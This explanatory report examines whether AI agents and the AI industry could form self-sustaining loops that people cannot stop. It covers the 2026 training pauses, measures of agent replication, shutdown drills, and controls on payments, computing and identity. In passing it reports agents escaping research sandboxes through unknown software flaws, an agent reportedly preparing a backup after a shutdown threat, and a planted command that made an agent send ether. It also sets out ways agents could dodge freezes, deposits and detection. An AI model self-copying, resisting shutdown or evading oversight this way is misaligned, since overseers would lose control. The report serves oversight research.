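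If AI systems replace most workers, people lose their wages and can no longer exert pressure by withholding their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace workers with AI, because companies that insist on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive. People will also have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon replace. With fewer skilled people available, employers will have more reason to use AI, which will further reduce the incentive to learn those skills.

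When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep it in others. Voters might try to protect jobs through legislation, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more workers and have more money to spend. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies also has less need to keep its citizens satisfied. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain wealthy but make fewer of the decisions that matter. In the worst one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs.

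The economist Tyler Cowen finds this unconvincing. He expects many competing AI systems with human owners to keep one another in check, and sees no good reason to think they would collude against people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the argument doesn't require collusion, and the paper itself says that no coordinated power-seeking is necessary. Competition among AI systems could even make things worse, because each owner would have to hand over more decisions to keep up.

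Cowen's point about ownership is harder to answer. An owner who delegates every decision to an AI system still receives the profits and can, in principle, take the decisions back. Mowshowitz replies that some people will deliberately release AI systems that nobody controls, and that owners who insist on control will lose to those who don't. The first claim is plausible, but the systems released so far have struggled to support themselves. The second depends on how much human control slows companies down. Many companies could keep it if it made them 5% less efficient, and governments could require it of the others, but few could keep it if it made them ten times slower.

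Retired people are also a reason to doubt that institutions serve people mainly because they need their labor. Retirees do little paid work, yet many governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that voting has only ever existed alongside an economy and an army that needed people, so nobody knows how well it would work without that need. That is true, but it also makes their claim very hard to test in advance. Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees with the paper, doubts that taxes are the crucial link between governments and citizens. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or refuse to work.

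### The pauses of 2026

The behaviour of AI companies in 2026 is a smaller test of whether competition prevents anyone from stopping. In February, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

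In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some of their work. The table lists the main stops and delays of the year.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long | What it continued |
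|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Other research and customer products |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Lower-risk training |
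| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October | Customer products |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September | Work on a later version |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |

Reinforcement learning, or training with rewards, comes after pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

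OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. It was only a partial pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff reviewed each kind of research work separately before letting it resume. They isolated risky work from the internet, removed shared services that agents might exploit, and expanded automatic monitoring. If monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the largest run restarted on 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers.

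OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. This rough measure of the cost of oversight suggests that a leading company can afford more of it than Kulveit and colleagues might expect. However, the estimate leaves out researchers' lost time, and OpenAI says the new security standards caused great cost and delay.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training got limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed work on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training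 after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company had barred internet access for training its most advanced models.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within the limits of its tasks and telling users what it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. Customers waited longer for an update but could keep using the model already available.

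Anthropic's pretraining delay is the most significant of these decisions, because no incident forced it. WPXI reports that Amodei announced it on 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, and said he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have meanwhile moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them. It also reports that Anthropic is moving sensitive training to isolated computers to make the models harder to steal.

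### Whether the companies could stop for longer

Anthropic delayed a major project without waiting for its competitors to do the same, nine months after it had dropped its promise to pause. Competition therefore does not always prevent a company from pausing alone, and the change in policy was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do.

But the pauses were short compared with the leads companies have over their competitors. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead could pause for six weeks and still be ahead, but it would probably fall behind if it paused for six months.

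The gains from AI-assisted research would also outweigh the progress lost in a six-week pause. If Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks of the year and ran at 1.9 times the old rate for the other 46, it would still average about 1.7 times the old rate. The actual loss should be smaller because smaller-scale research continues during the pause. As research gets faster, however, a company loses more progress in each week of a pause, so pauses may become harder to justify as they become more useful.

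The pauses did little to interrupt the financial loop. Both companies kept selling their existing models, and OpenAI released a major new one soon after its first pause. Investors do not seem to have objected to Anthropic's delay, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's rise is weak evidence and may have had other causes.

The pauses therefore show that an AI company can stop some work despite competition. They don't show whether a company could sustain a long pause while its competitors continued, because none tried. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

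Anthropic may face a harder decision in January. If its safety work is behind schedule and its competitors have released better models, it could lose customers as well as time by extending the delay. If it extended the delay anyway, that would be much stronger evidence that a company can stop when stopping could hurt its business.

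## How the cases compare and how a self-sustaining loop would be detected

The cases differ in what drove them, how fast they grew and how they ended. In the table, "no switch" means that no single person or group could stop the system alone. "Profit" means that those who could stop it gained from it. "Speed" means that it moved faster than people reacted. "Notice" means that people did not see it or did not realize how serious it was.

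| Case | Reward | Who or what acts | Link that closes the loop | What limited growth | Obstacles | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | New bitcoins | Miners | More security raises the price (little evidence) | Fixed supply of new coins, cost of power | No switch, profit | Nothing; China's ban halved it for a few months |
| Ethereum mining | New ether | Miners | As for Bitcoin | As for Bitcoin | No switch, profit | Users replaced mining in 2022 |
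| Flash crash | Trading profit, avoided losses | Trading programs | Falling prices drive buyers away | Size of the order, buyers' return | Speed | A five-second pause, perhaps helped by labels on late price reports |
| Pricing software | Profit | Pricing programs | High prices teach programs to choose high prices | Customers leave if prices rise too far | Notice, profit | Nothing so far |
| Truth Terminal's token | Rising token price | Speculators, an AI account, its maker | A higher price attracts attention and buyers | Supply of new buyers | No switch for the token, profit | Buyers lost interest |
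| Spore.fun | Rising token price | AI agents, speculators, developers | Token money pays for child agents | Snipers, too few buyers | None; developers had a kill switch | Buyers lost interest |
| iLands | Payment for small jobs | AI agents | Missing: income did not pay for copies | Too few customers | None; the company could end it | Nothing; the company covered much of the cost |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Test score | AI agents | Shared discoveries attract more agents | OpenAI set the number of agents | Notice, speed | Hugging Face locked agents out; OpenAI shut them down |
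| AI developers | Revenue, investment | Companies, staff, AI models | Better models bring money and faster research | Investors' money, computing, power | Profit, no switch for the whole industry | Short pauses only |

Most of the systems that no single party could switch off grew slowly, and most of the fast ones had somebody who could intervene. Bitcoin's computing power doubled about every year and a half between 2021 and 2025, which left plenty of time for debate. The flash crash took minutes, but a single exchange ran the E-mini market and could intervene. Truth Terminal's token was the exception. Its price doubled every two or three days on average until the peak, but only the price grew, and it collapsed without anyone intervening. Agents that copied themselves across many companies would spread just as fast and become more able to act as they did, which is a good reason to prepare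 for them before any exist.

Growth usually ended because the system ran short of buyers, customers or money. When people stopped something deliberately, they had often prepared for it. The Chicago exchange had written its pause rule before the crash, and Ethereum's developers added the difficulty bomb seven years before they abandoned mining. OpenAI was less prepared and took almost two months after the first warning to block the test completely.

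All of these cases also came to public attention, so they can't show how common hidden loops are. Even the study of German petrol prices depended on a rule that makes stations report every change.

### Four measurements

Fast growth alone is weak evidence that a system sustains itself. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that only about 185,000 had posted or commented by October. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. The paper also cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million accounts. The growth probably ended because the people who had created the agents lost interest.

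Four measurements would help to distinguish such growth from a self-sustaining loop that people cannot stop in time:

- reproduction ratio: the average number of further events that each event directly causes;
- replacement ratio: the number of new copies that agents create, divided by the number of copies lost in the same period;
- outside share: the proportion of the agents' income that comes from customers outside the group;
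- response ratio: the time people need to stop the activity, divided by the time it takes to double.

A reproduction ratio below 1 means that a burst of activity dies out unless something outside keeps restarting it. As with the research loop at AI companies, each round then adds less than the last, and the total is limited:

total events = events with an outside cause ÷ (1 − reproduction ratio)

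If news prompts 100 sales and each sale triggers an average of 0.5 more, the total is 200. At a ratio of 0.9, the total is 1,000. If the ratio is above 1, the activity can grow until something it depends on runs out. The ratio for Spore.fun's agents fell below 1 in their third generation.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated this ratio for E-mini price changes from their timing. During the flash crash it rose from about 0.72 to 0.95. At a constant ratio of 0.72, each outside event would lead to a total of about 3.6 price changes, and at 0.95 it would lead to 20. Nine days earlier, a cut to Greece's credit rating had caused a similar fall in prices with similarly heavy trading, but the ratio barely moved. On the day of the crash, the ratio was already unusually high by 2:30 p.m., about 15 minutes before the worst of the fall, while the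 rate of trading was still similar to that on the earlier day. The ratio is promising as an early warning, but two days are too few to establish how often it would give false alarms.

To calculate the replacement ratio, investigators have to decide what counts as a new copy. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count an agent only if it is active and can help add more agents, so copying a model's files or renting a server is not enough. Investigators also have to check what caused the population to grow. When OpenAI launched another batch of agents during the Hugging Face attack, the population grew without the agents reproducing.

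Crawley and Tanaka compare additions with losses in a simple mathematical model. Suppose a successful attempt adds two agents for every agent taking part, and people remove 10% of the population during each attempt. The population then grows only if more than 5% of attempts succeed. If agents work alone, this threshold is the same for ten agents as for a thousand. But agents that cooperate may succeed more often in larger groups. If ten agents succeed 2% of the time and a thousand succeed 8% of the time, the small group dies out and the large one multiplies, even though the agents are identical, so a safety test on ten agents would give false reassurance. The model assumes that computing power never becomes scarce and that large groups are no easier to find, and either assumption may lead it to overestimate how fast a large group would grow.

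The outside share prevents agents from appearing profitable merely because they pay one another. If 100 agents each receive $3 a day from other agents in the group and spend $2 a day on computing, every agent's income exceeds its computing costs. But no money is coming into the group, and it loses $200 a day. Income from outside customers must also cover the group's costs. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive tests measure agents' revenue and costs together. Investigators would also have to record any stolen money or computing separately.

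### Why response time matters

The response ratio determines how much a system grows before people act. Suppose 100 agents are doing something harmful, their number doubles every six hours, and people need two days to respond. The number of agents will double eight times, growing 256-fold to 25,600, before anyone uses the switch.

The last column of this table gives the share of agents that people would have to remove each time they acted, merely to keep the population from growing:

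| Time between responses | Doublings | Growth before each response | Share to remove each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 | 2-fold | 50% |
| 12 hours | 2 | 4-fold | 75% |
| 1 day | 4 | 16-fold | 94% |
| 2 days | 8 | 256-fold | 99.6% |

Suppose the switch removes 95% of the agents. If people use it after two days, 1,280 of the 25,600 agents remain, and two days later there are about 328,000. A stronger switch that removes 99% leaves 256, which grow to about 65,500 in the same time. But if people use the 95% switch every day, the population shrinks. The first 100 agents become 1,600 after a day, and the switch reduces them to 80. Those 80 become 1,280 by the next day, and the switch reduces them to 64.

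Even a perfect switch would not undo what the 25,600 agents had already done. Earlier detection would prevent much of it. If the alarm sounded at ten agents instead of 100, there would be 2,560 agents after two days. But a more sensitive alarm would go off more often for harmless reasons, and people may learn to ignore it. An alarm is also useless if staff misjudge what it means, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

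Doubling times change, so people would have to keep measuring them. On OpenAI's message board, a forecast based on the first three hours would have been too high for that evening, and one based on the next three hours would have been too low for the week.

### When many agents do the same thing

Agents can act alike without influencing one another. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a market in which 3,505 AI agents traded their users' real ether for 21 days. Users set the strategies and could pause their agents, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades among 12 memecoins. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within an hour. In another burst, the agents made 438 sales of one token, typically less than ten seconds apart.

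The agents could not send each other messages, but each purchase of FEET raised the trading volume and price momentum that later agents saw, which could have created a reinforcing loop. However, all the agents read the same market data and used the same model and prompt template, so many might have bought FEET anyway. Barton and colleagues do not isolate a cause, but they think these shared features probably amplified the herding common in speculative markets.

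In tests before the launch, moving a sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the agents' shared prompt to the first raised the share of their reasoning that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. A change like this can affect thousands of agents at once without any feedback between them.

Correlated behaviour can still do serious harm. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that copies of the same agent may make the same mistakes, which then do not cancel out across the economy. Using more varied models and prompts would address this by making agents less alike, whereas stopping a loop requires breaking the connection between one agent's action and the next.

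To test whether agents' purchases of FEET cause one another, the operator of a test market could give a random half of the agents market data that leaves out other agents' recent purchases. If those agents bought FEET just as often as the rest, the purchases were probably not causing one another.

Statistical estimates alone may suggest a self-sustaining loop where none exists. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) tested the same kind of model on simulated events that occurred independently, but more often in some periods than in others. The true reproduction ratio was zero, but the estimate was close to 1 because events clustered in a busy period look as if they trigger one another. Filimonov and Sornette stand by their earlier results, which used periods of 10 to 30 minutes to keep conditions roughly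 constant. On 6 May 2010, however, conditions changed within minutes, so the peak of 0.95 deserves some caution.

### Shutdown drills and withdrawn subsidies

A shutdown drill would measure the response time directly. An operator could choose a group of agents, tell staff without advance notice to stop them, and record how long it took, how many agents they missed and whether other agents replaced them. In a real shutdown in July, OpenAI missed one of the models it was trying to stop.

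Operators would learn more by warning the agents in some drills and not in others. A sudden shutdown would not have revealed the backup that Vechen's agent reportedly prepared after his threat.

A drill should also continue after the agents stop, because some systems replace what they lose, as Bitcoin's network did after China's ban. If stopping a tenth of the agents makes the rest multiply faster, the first day's result overstates the shutdown's lasting effect. A drill on a company's own servers also can't show whether other companies would cooperate if the agents had spread to theirs.

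Withdrawing a subsidy tests whether agents can pay for themselves. iLands, for example, could stop covering the costs of 1,000 agents and compare them with agents it still supported. Choosing the 1,000 at random would keep the company from picking agents that had recently been lucky. The test would have to last longer than the agents' savings, since an agent with $5 could run for three weeks at 23 cents a day without any customers.

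Spore.fun's agents also relied on their developers' defences against snipers. Such help is a subsidy, just as money is, so a fair test would have to withdraw both. If agents stop when the help ends, their growth depended on the sponsor. If they keep running and pay for copies that do the same, that is very strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

The test carries some risk because agents short of money might send more spam or steal computing. A closed simulation would be safer but would have no real customers. The operator could instead let the agents sell to real people while limiting how many messages they send and how many copies they make.

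### Monitoring tools and their gaps

A good record of what agents do would make most of these measurements possible. For each of the 7.5 million decisions in DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues could connect the user's instructions to the agent's reasoning, its action and any resulting trade, so they could tell whether a bad trade came from a contradictory instruction, a model error or the market. But the company that ran the market also wrote the study, which covers one model trading 12 tokens for three weeks.

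Automatic safeguards could act on such records. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, suggests that regulators could require them in safety-critical areas. The systems would have to stop interacting or return to earlier strategies if their behaviour passed a set limit. The survey also suggests staggering updates so that many agents do not change at once, and limiting how many can interact. However, the research it reviews on destabilising dynamics mostly uses small, abstract games and simple learning programs, which are a poor guide to where to set those limits.

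Agents' normal behaviour also changes as they interact. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adapts a method from factory quality control that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its usual range. The paper argues that a fixed range is useless when behaviour drifts in this way. But if the range moves with the agents, it could rise along with a measurement that climbs slowly enough, as profit margins might under pricing software, and the alarm would never sound.

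Developers would have to test agents in groups to detect a self-sustaining loop. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably predict a group's behavior from its individual members, but Hadfield and Koh report that there are few tests for groups. Crawley and Tanaka propose running gradually larger groups in controlled environments to estimate the size at which a group would gain agents faster than it lost them. Developers would have to repeat this for each new generation of models, because more capable agents might sustain a loop in a smaller group.

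Counting agents may be impossible outside a single company's platform. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an operator can monitor the agents that interact through its platform, but open environments have no such operator. Methods for combining partial records from several organisations are at an early stage. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that people and companies have. An investigator who finds 500 accounts may therefore be unable to tell whether they belong to 500 agents or to one, which would make it impossible to calculate a replacement ratio.

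Even complete records are of limited use if checking them costs too much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that computing keeps making it cheaper for agents to do work, while checking the work still takes human time. It calls tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "runaway risk zone". Companies may still profit from using agents for these tasks, because other people bear part of the cost of any mistakes. The argument is theoretical, but DX Terminal Pro illustrates how much checking could be involved. Spending one minute on each of its 7.5 million decisions would take one person more than 60 years of full-time work.

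AI models could do much of the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that they may share the blind spots of the agents they check and so create false confidence. The four measurements partly avoid this difficulty, because counting copies, removals and payments doesn't require anyone to judge every decision. People can also check a random sample, which works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. If 100 of the 7.5 million decisions were dangerous, a random sample of 4,900 would have about a 6% chance of including any of them.

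## Who could intervene, and how

The copying agents in the worked example grew at a rate that depended on their earnings, their running costs, the price of a copy and the takedown rate. Different people control each of these. Customers and platforms affect what agents earn, payment companies can cut them off from their savings, cloud companies set the price of a copy, and courts can make somebody pay for the damage. Using these powers also creates difficulties for people who run agents honestly.

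### The reward

Changing the reward is easiest when one organisation sets it. OpenAI trains its own models, so it can stop rewarding them for answers they got by breaking into something. Ethereum's users needed seven years and broad agreement to replace mining rewards. Nobody sets the reward for an agent that sells small jobs to strangers, so people can only make those jobs less profitable.

Qu and colleagues suggest adding economic friction for fully automated participants, such as a charge on messages. Suppose an agent like those on iLands costs 23 cents a day to run, sends five emails a day and sells one $25 job for every 200 emails. Each sale then takes 40 days, and the agent spends $9.20 and keeps $15.80. If email providers charged eight cents for each message to a stranger, the agent would pay another $16 per sale and lose 20 cents. A person who wrote to 20 strangers a week would pay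 $1.60 a week. The providers would have to introduce the charge together, since senders could otherwise switch to a provider without one.

The charge mainly deters agents that earn little per message, and those are not necessarily the harmful ones. An agent that made $500 from fraud with the same 200 emails would pay the $16 and continue, so the charge could drive out honest agents first.

Competition may cut agents' profits without anyone intervening. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball writes that he expects agents to bid down the price of online odd jobs until the pay barely covers their computing costs. He thinks many would then look for better-paid work, including blackmail based on embarrassing facts buried in public datasets.

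### Payments

A bank can freeze an account or reverse a mistaken transfer. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) explain that this is much harder on a blockchain, because no institution can refuse or reverse a payment and wallets don't carry their owners' names. Smart contracts also pay automatically, so people can do business with strangers or programs they have no reason to trust.

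The main example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Investigators may be unable to connect the scheme to the agent, and even if they find the agent and shut it down, the contract can go on taking money from new victims. The agent could also publish a contract that pays a bounty for a crime, and someone might take up the offer long after the agent had stopped.

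Marino and Juels acknowledge that people can sometimes intervene. Ethereum's users reversed the theft from The DAO, and programmers can include a way out when they write a contract. Exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can identify customers and turn them away. The companies behind some stablecoins can freeze tokens in a particular wallet, which matters for Automaton agents because they pay in stablecoins. But the company has to know which wallet to freeze, and an agent that expected a freeze could swap its stablecoins for ether within seconds. It could also use exchanges in countries with lax rules.

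Marino and Juels call for research into several guardrails. Each has a price and a likely way around it:

| Guardrail | How it works | Cost to honest users | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The wallet refuses payments above a set amount | Large purchases need another method | The agent opens many wallets |
| Multi-signature wallet | Payments need a second key, held by a person or a more trusted agent | Somebody has to be available | The agent earns money into a different wallet |
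| Reversible payments | A payment becomes final only after a delay | Sellers wait for their money | Sellers insist on ordinary payments |
| Kill switch in a smart contract | A key holder can stop the contract | Users have to trust the key holder | The agent writes a contract without one |
| Monitoring | Exchanges and wallet companies look for suspicious patterns | False alarms and less privacy | The agent trades much as a person would |
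| Human approval | A person confirms unusual payments, perhaps with a fingerprint | Delay | People approve requests without reading them |

These guardrails would work best against accidents. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to send a $100 tip and instead sent tokens worth $450,000. A wallet with a $500 daily limit would have blocked the payment. The same limit would also have reduced the loss when an attacker planted a command that made another agent, AIxbt, send $100,000 in ether. But the limit has to be built into the wallet, because if it is only an instruction to the agent, whatever confuses the agent may also make it ignore the limit.

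The same tools do little against an agent that its developer has released to avoid control, because the developer would choose a wallet without them. Marino and Juels also want to apply the guardrails only to AI agents, so that other cryptocurrency users will accept them. That requires telling agents from people, which Marino and Juels acknowledge is difficult on a blockchain.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

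The American government has tried to stop a financial program that nobody controlled. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hide where money came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws 10 ether to a new wallet by proving mathematically that they know the code for one of the deposits. The proof does not reveal which deposit, so an outsider cannot tell which depositor is withdrawing. In May 2020, the developers permanently gave up their power to change the main contracts.

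On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. That figure was close to the total that had ever passed through Tornado Cash, and analysts traced only about $1.5 billion of it to crime. Other users wanted privacy, including Vitalik Buterin, who said he had used it to donate to Ukraine.

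The contracts kept running, so the sanctions worked through the people and companies around them. GitHub took down the code, Circle froze its dollar tokens at the listed addresses, and the project's website went offline. Deposits fell by about two-thirds within a month. The drop also weakened privacy for the remaining users, because each had fewer others to hide among.

Many of Ethereum's validators cooperated too. By November 2022, nearly 80% of new blocks came through software that left out transactions involving the listed addresses. But only one validator has to include a transaction for it to go through. If one block in five is open to such transactions, the average wait is five blocks, or about a minute.

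Use of Tornado Cash later recovered, with about $1.9 billion going into it in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023. North Korean hackers returned to it that year after police had seized the servers of Sinbad, a rival service that the authorities could shut down because somebody was operating it.

Six users challenged the sanctions in court, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. On 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in their favour. The law behind the sanctions, passed in 1977, lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest. The judges reasoned that a thing is property only if its owner can keep others from using it, and nobody can do that with an immutable smart contract. They left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025,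 and the following month a district court barred it from enforcing the original designation.

The ruling covers only one sanctions law and contracts that nobody can change. Its reasoning wouldn't necessarily protect the money in an agent's wallet or the computers the agent runs on, because somebody can control the money and somebody owns the computers. But an agent could leave behind an immutable contract that American sanctions law might not reach.

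Giving up control didn't protect the developers from prosecution. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It released him under electronic monitoring in February 2025 to prepare his appeal. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. American prosecutors also charged a third developer, Roman Semenov, but he had not been arrested by then. Later that month, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. Prosecuting developers may discourage similar projects, but it cannot stop software that already runs without them.

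### Separate markets for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose limiting how freely markets of AI agents connect to the human economy. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, call the strength of this connection permeability. They expect a vast, highly permeable agent economy to develop by accident if no one intervenes, and say a crash like the one in May 2010 could then spread from agents' trades to people's savings.

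Giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money could reduce permeability. Suppose agents hold five million credits, nominally worth a dollar each, and the exchange converts at most $50,000 worth a day. A panic among the agents could then cause only $50,000 of selling a day outside their economy. But converting everything would take 100 days, so anyone who expected trouble would try to convert their credits before others did, just as investors may sell early when they expect a trading halt.

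A separate currency would not necessarily stop agents from multiplying. Tomašev and colleagues suggest linking some agent currencies to shared computing. If agents could earn credits from each other and spend them on servers, they could pay for copies of themselves without ordinary money. Whoever supplied the servers would still have to limit how many each agent could rent.

The restrictions also make agents less useful. An assistant that books hotels needs money that hotels accept, and Tomašev and colleagues say that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless. No single company or government can choose the level of permeability, because it depends on everyone's decisions about whom to trade with. If one marketplace sealed itself off alone, it might lose its customers to one that didn't.

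Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight for agent markets. AI systems would watch transactions and flag suspicious ones, a second automated system could temporarily freeze an account or payment, and human experts would review the hardest cases. The two automated tiers would act faster than people can.

False alarms could make it expensive to hold suspicious payments for human review. Suppose agents make a million payments a day, ten of them fraudulent, and the system flags 1,000, including all ten. The other 990 would be legitimate payments delayed by mistake. If each review took ten minutes, checking all 1,000 would take about 167 hours a day, the work of 21 full-time staff. Automatic review of the easy cases would reduce the work, but criminals would try to make fraudulent payments look like easy cases.

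Qu and colleagues also prefer changing agents' surroundings to regulating the agents directly. Besides friction, they suggest watching for unusual patterns in how agents acquire computing, and requiring proof that a participant is human where it matters. These measures apply to agents that would rather avoid oversight. Tomašev and colleagues mostly rely on agents joining a supervised market for its better services, and on expelling those that break its rules. That would do more to protect well-behaved agents from one another's mistakes than to stop an agent that never joined. Tomašev and colleagues also mention a ban on doing business with unregistered agents, which would combine the two approaches.

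They recommend trying such markets on a small scale first, for example to manage a university campus's electricity. A trial could show how often the safeguards delay legitimate payments, but it would provide less evidence of how well they work against agents that persistently try to get around them.

### Computing

An agent can keep its money in a wallet nobody can freeze, but it still needs computers to run on. Because copying ordinary software costs almost nothing, Ball calls the cost of running a model the only limit on copying that is inherent to AI. Cloud companies can raise that cost or refuse service.

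A refundable deposit would slow copying at little cost to most customers. Suppose every new cloud account in the worked example required a $90 deposit, which the company returned after 90 days. Each copy would then need $100 at the start instead of $10, and growth before removals would drop from 10% a day to 1%, rising to about 1.4% once the refunds began. Removing 2% of the agents a day would then shrink the population. An honest customer who could have earned 5% interest on the money would lose about $1.10, but somebody without $90 to spare couldn't open an account.

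The deposit works only if most companies require it. A company that doesn't require it gains customers, and Conway Cloud already advertises servers without accounts or identity checks. Ball expects groups of agents to spread across dozens of cloud companies and to combine models from different developers, so that no single company sees the whole group. Agents might also steal computing instead of renting it.

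Companies can also look for copying. One sign would be a new account that receives its first payment from a wallet belonging to an existing customer's program, then immediately downloads that program's files. Many businesses do something similar when they expand, so the company would have to ask about it before closing the account. An agent could hide the connection by sending the money through Tornado Cash.

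Developers that keep their models on their own computers have more direct power, as Google had over the copies that Vechen's agent made. Nobody has comparable power over an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. For this reason, arguments about self-sovereign agents often become arguments about whether companies should publish such models.

### Identity

Tomašev and colleagues suggest making agents easier to identify with verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates that an issuer signs and anyone can check. A marketplace might certify that an agent has completed 200 sales, or a registration office might certify which company is responsible for it. A seller of computing power could require the certificate before opening an account, and the issuer could revoke it if the agent broke the rules.

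The proposal would also link each agent to a permanent identifier that its owner can use on any platform. One recommended version for valuable agents records identifiers on the Bitcoin blockchain so that nobody can censor them, but then a regulator's order could not remove them either. The regulator would have to act on the certificates instead, and sellers would have to check those certificates every time.

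A related tool, proof of personhood, is meant to show that an account belongs to a unique person. Worldcoin does this by scanning people's irises, while BrightID relies on other verified people who know them. This would stop one agent from posing as hundreds of people. It would also exclude anyone who cannot or will not take part, and the theft of a database of identity records would be a serious loss of privacy. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which Tornado Cash also uses, so that people could prove they were over 18, for example, without revealing who they were. But the better such a system prevents outsiders from linking a person's activities, the less it helps an investigator count the agents that person owns.

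People may also sell their identities. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a website where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world, and an agent could hire someone there to pass a check. If this added $20 per copy in the worked example, the cost of each copy would rise from $10 to $30, and growth before removals would fall from 10% a day to about 3.3%. The check would still help, and the police could question the person hired.

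### Liability when the operator disappears

The law today holds people and companies responsible for what their software does. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the developers of an AI chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Suppose instead that the harm comes from an agent that has run for three years and rewritten much of its own code, and whose owner nobody can find. There is then nobody for a victim to sue or for a court to order to stop. Even if the original developer is found, it may be hard to prove that their choices caused the harm.

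One response is to give the agent a limited legal personality, as the law does for companies. Under the version Qu and colleagues discuss, a court could fine the agent or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. The agent would not have human rights. Victims could collect compensation from its assets even if nobody found the owner.

One obvious objection is that developers would use the agent to avoid liability. Suppose a developer leaves $1,000 in an agent's wallet and collects $40,000 of its profits, and the agent then causes $50,000 of damage. If victims can sue only the agent, they get $1,000 and the developer keeps the $40,000. Qu and colleagues therefore want people who enable or profit from the agent to also remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards.

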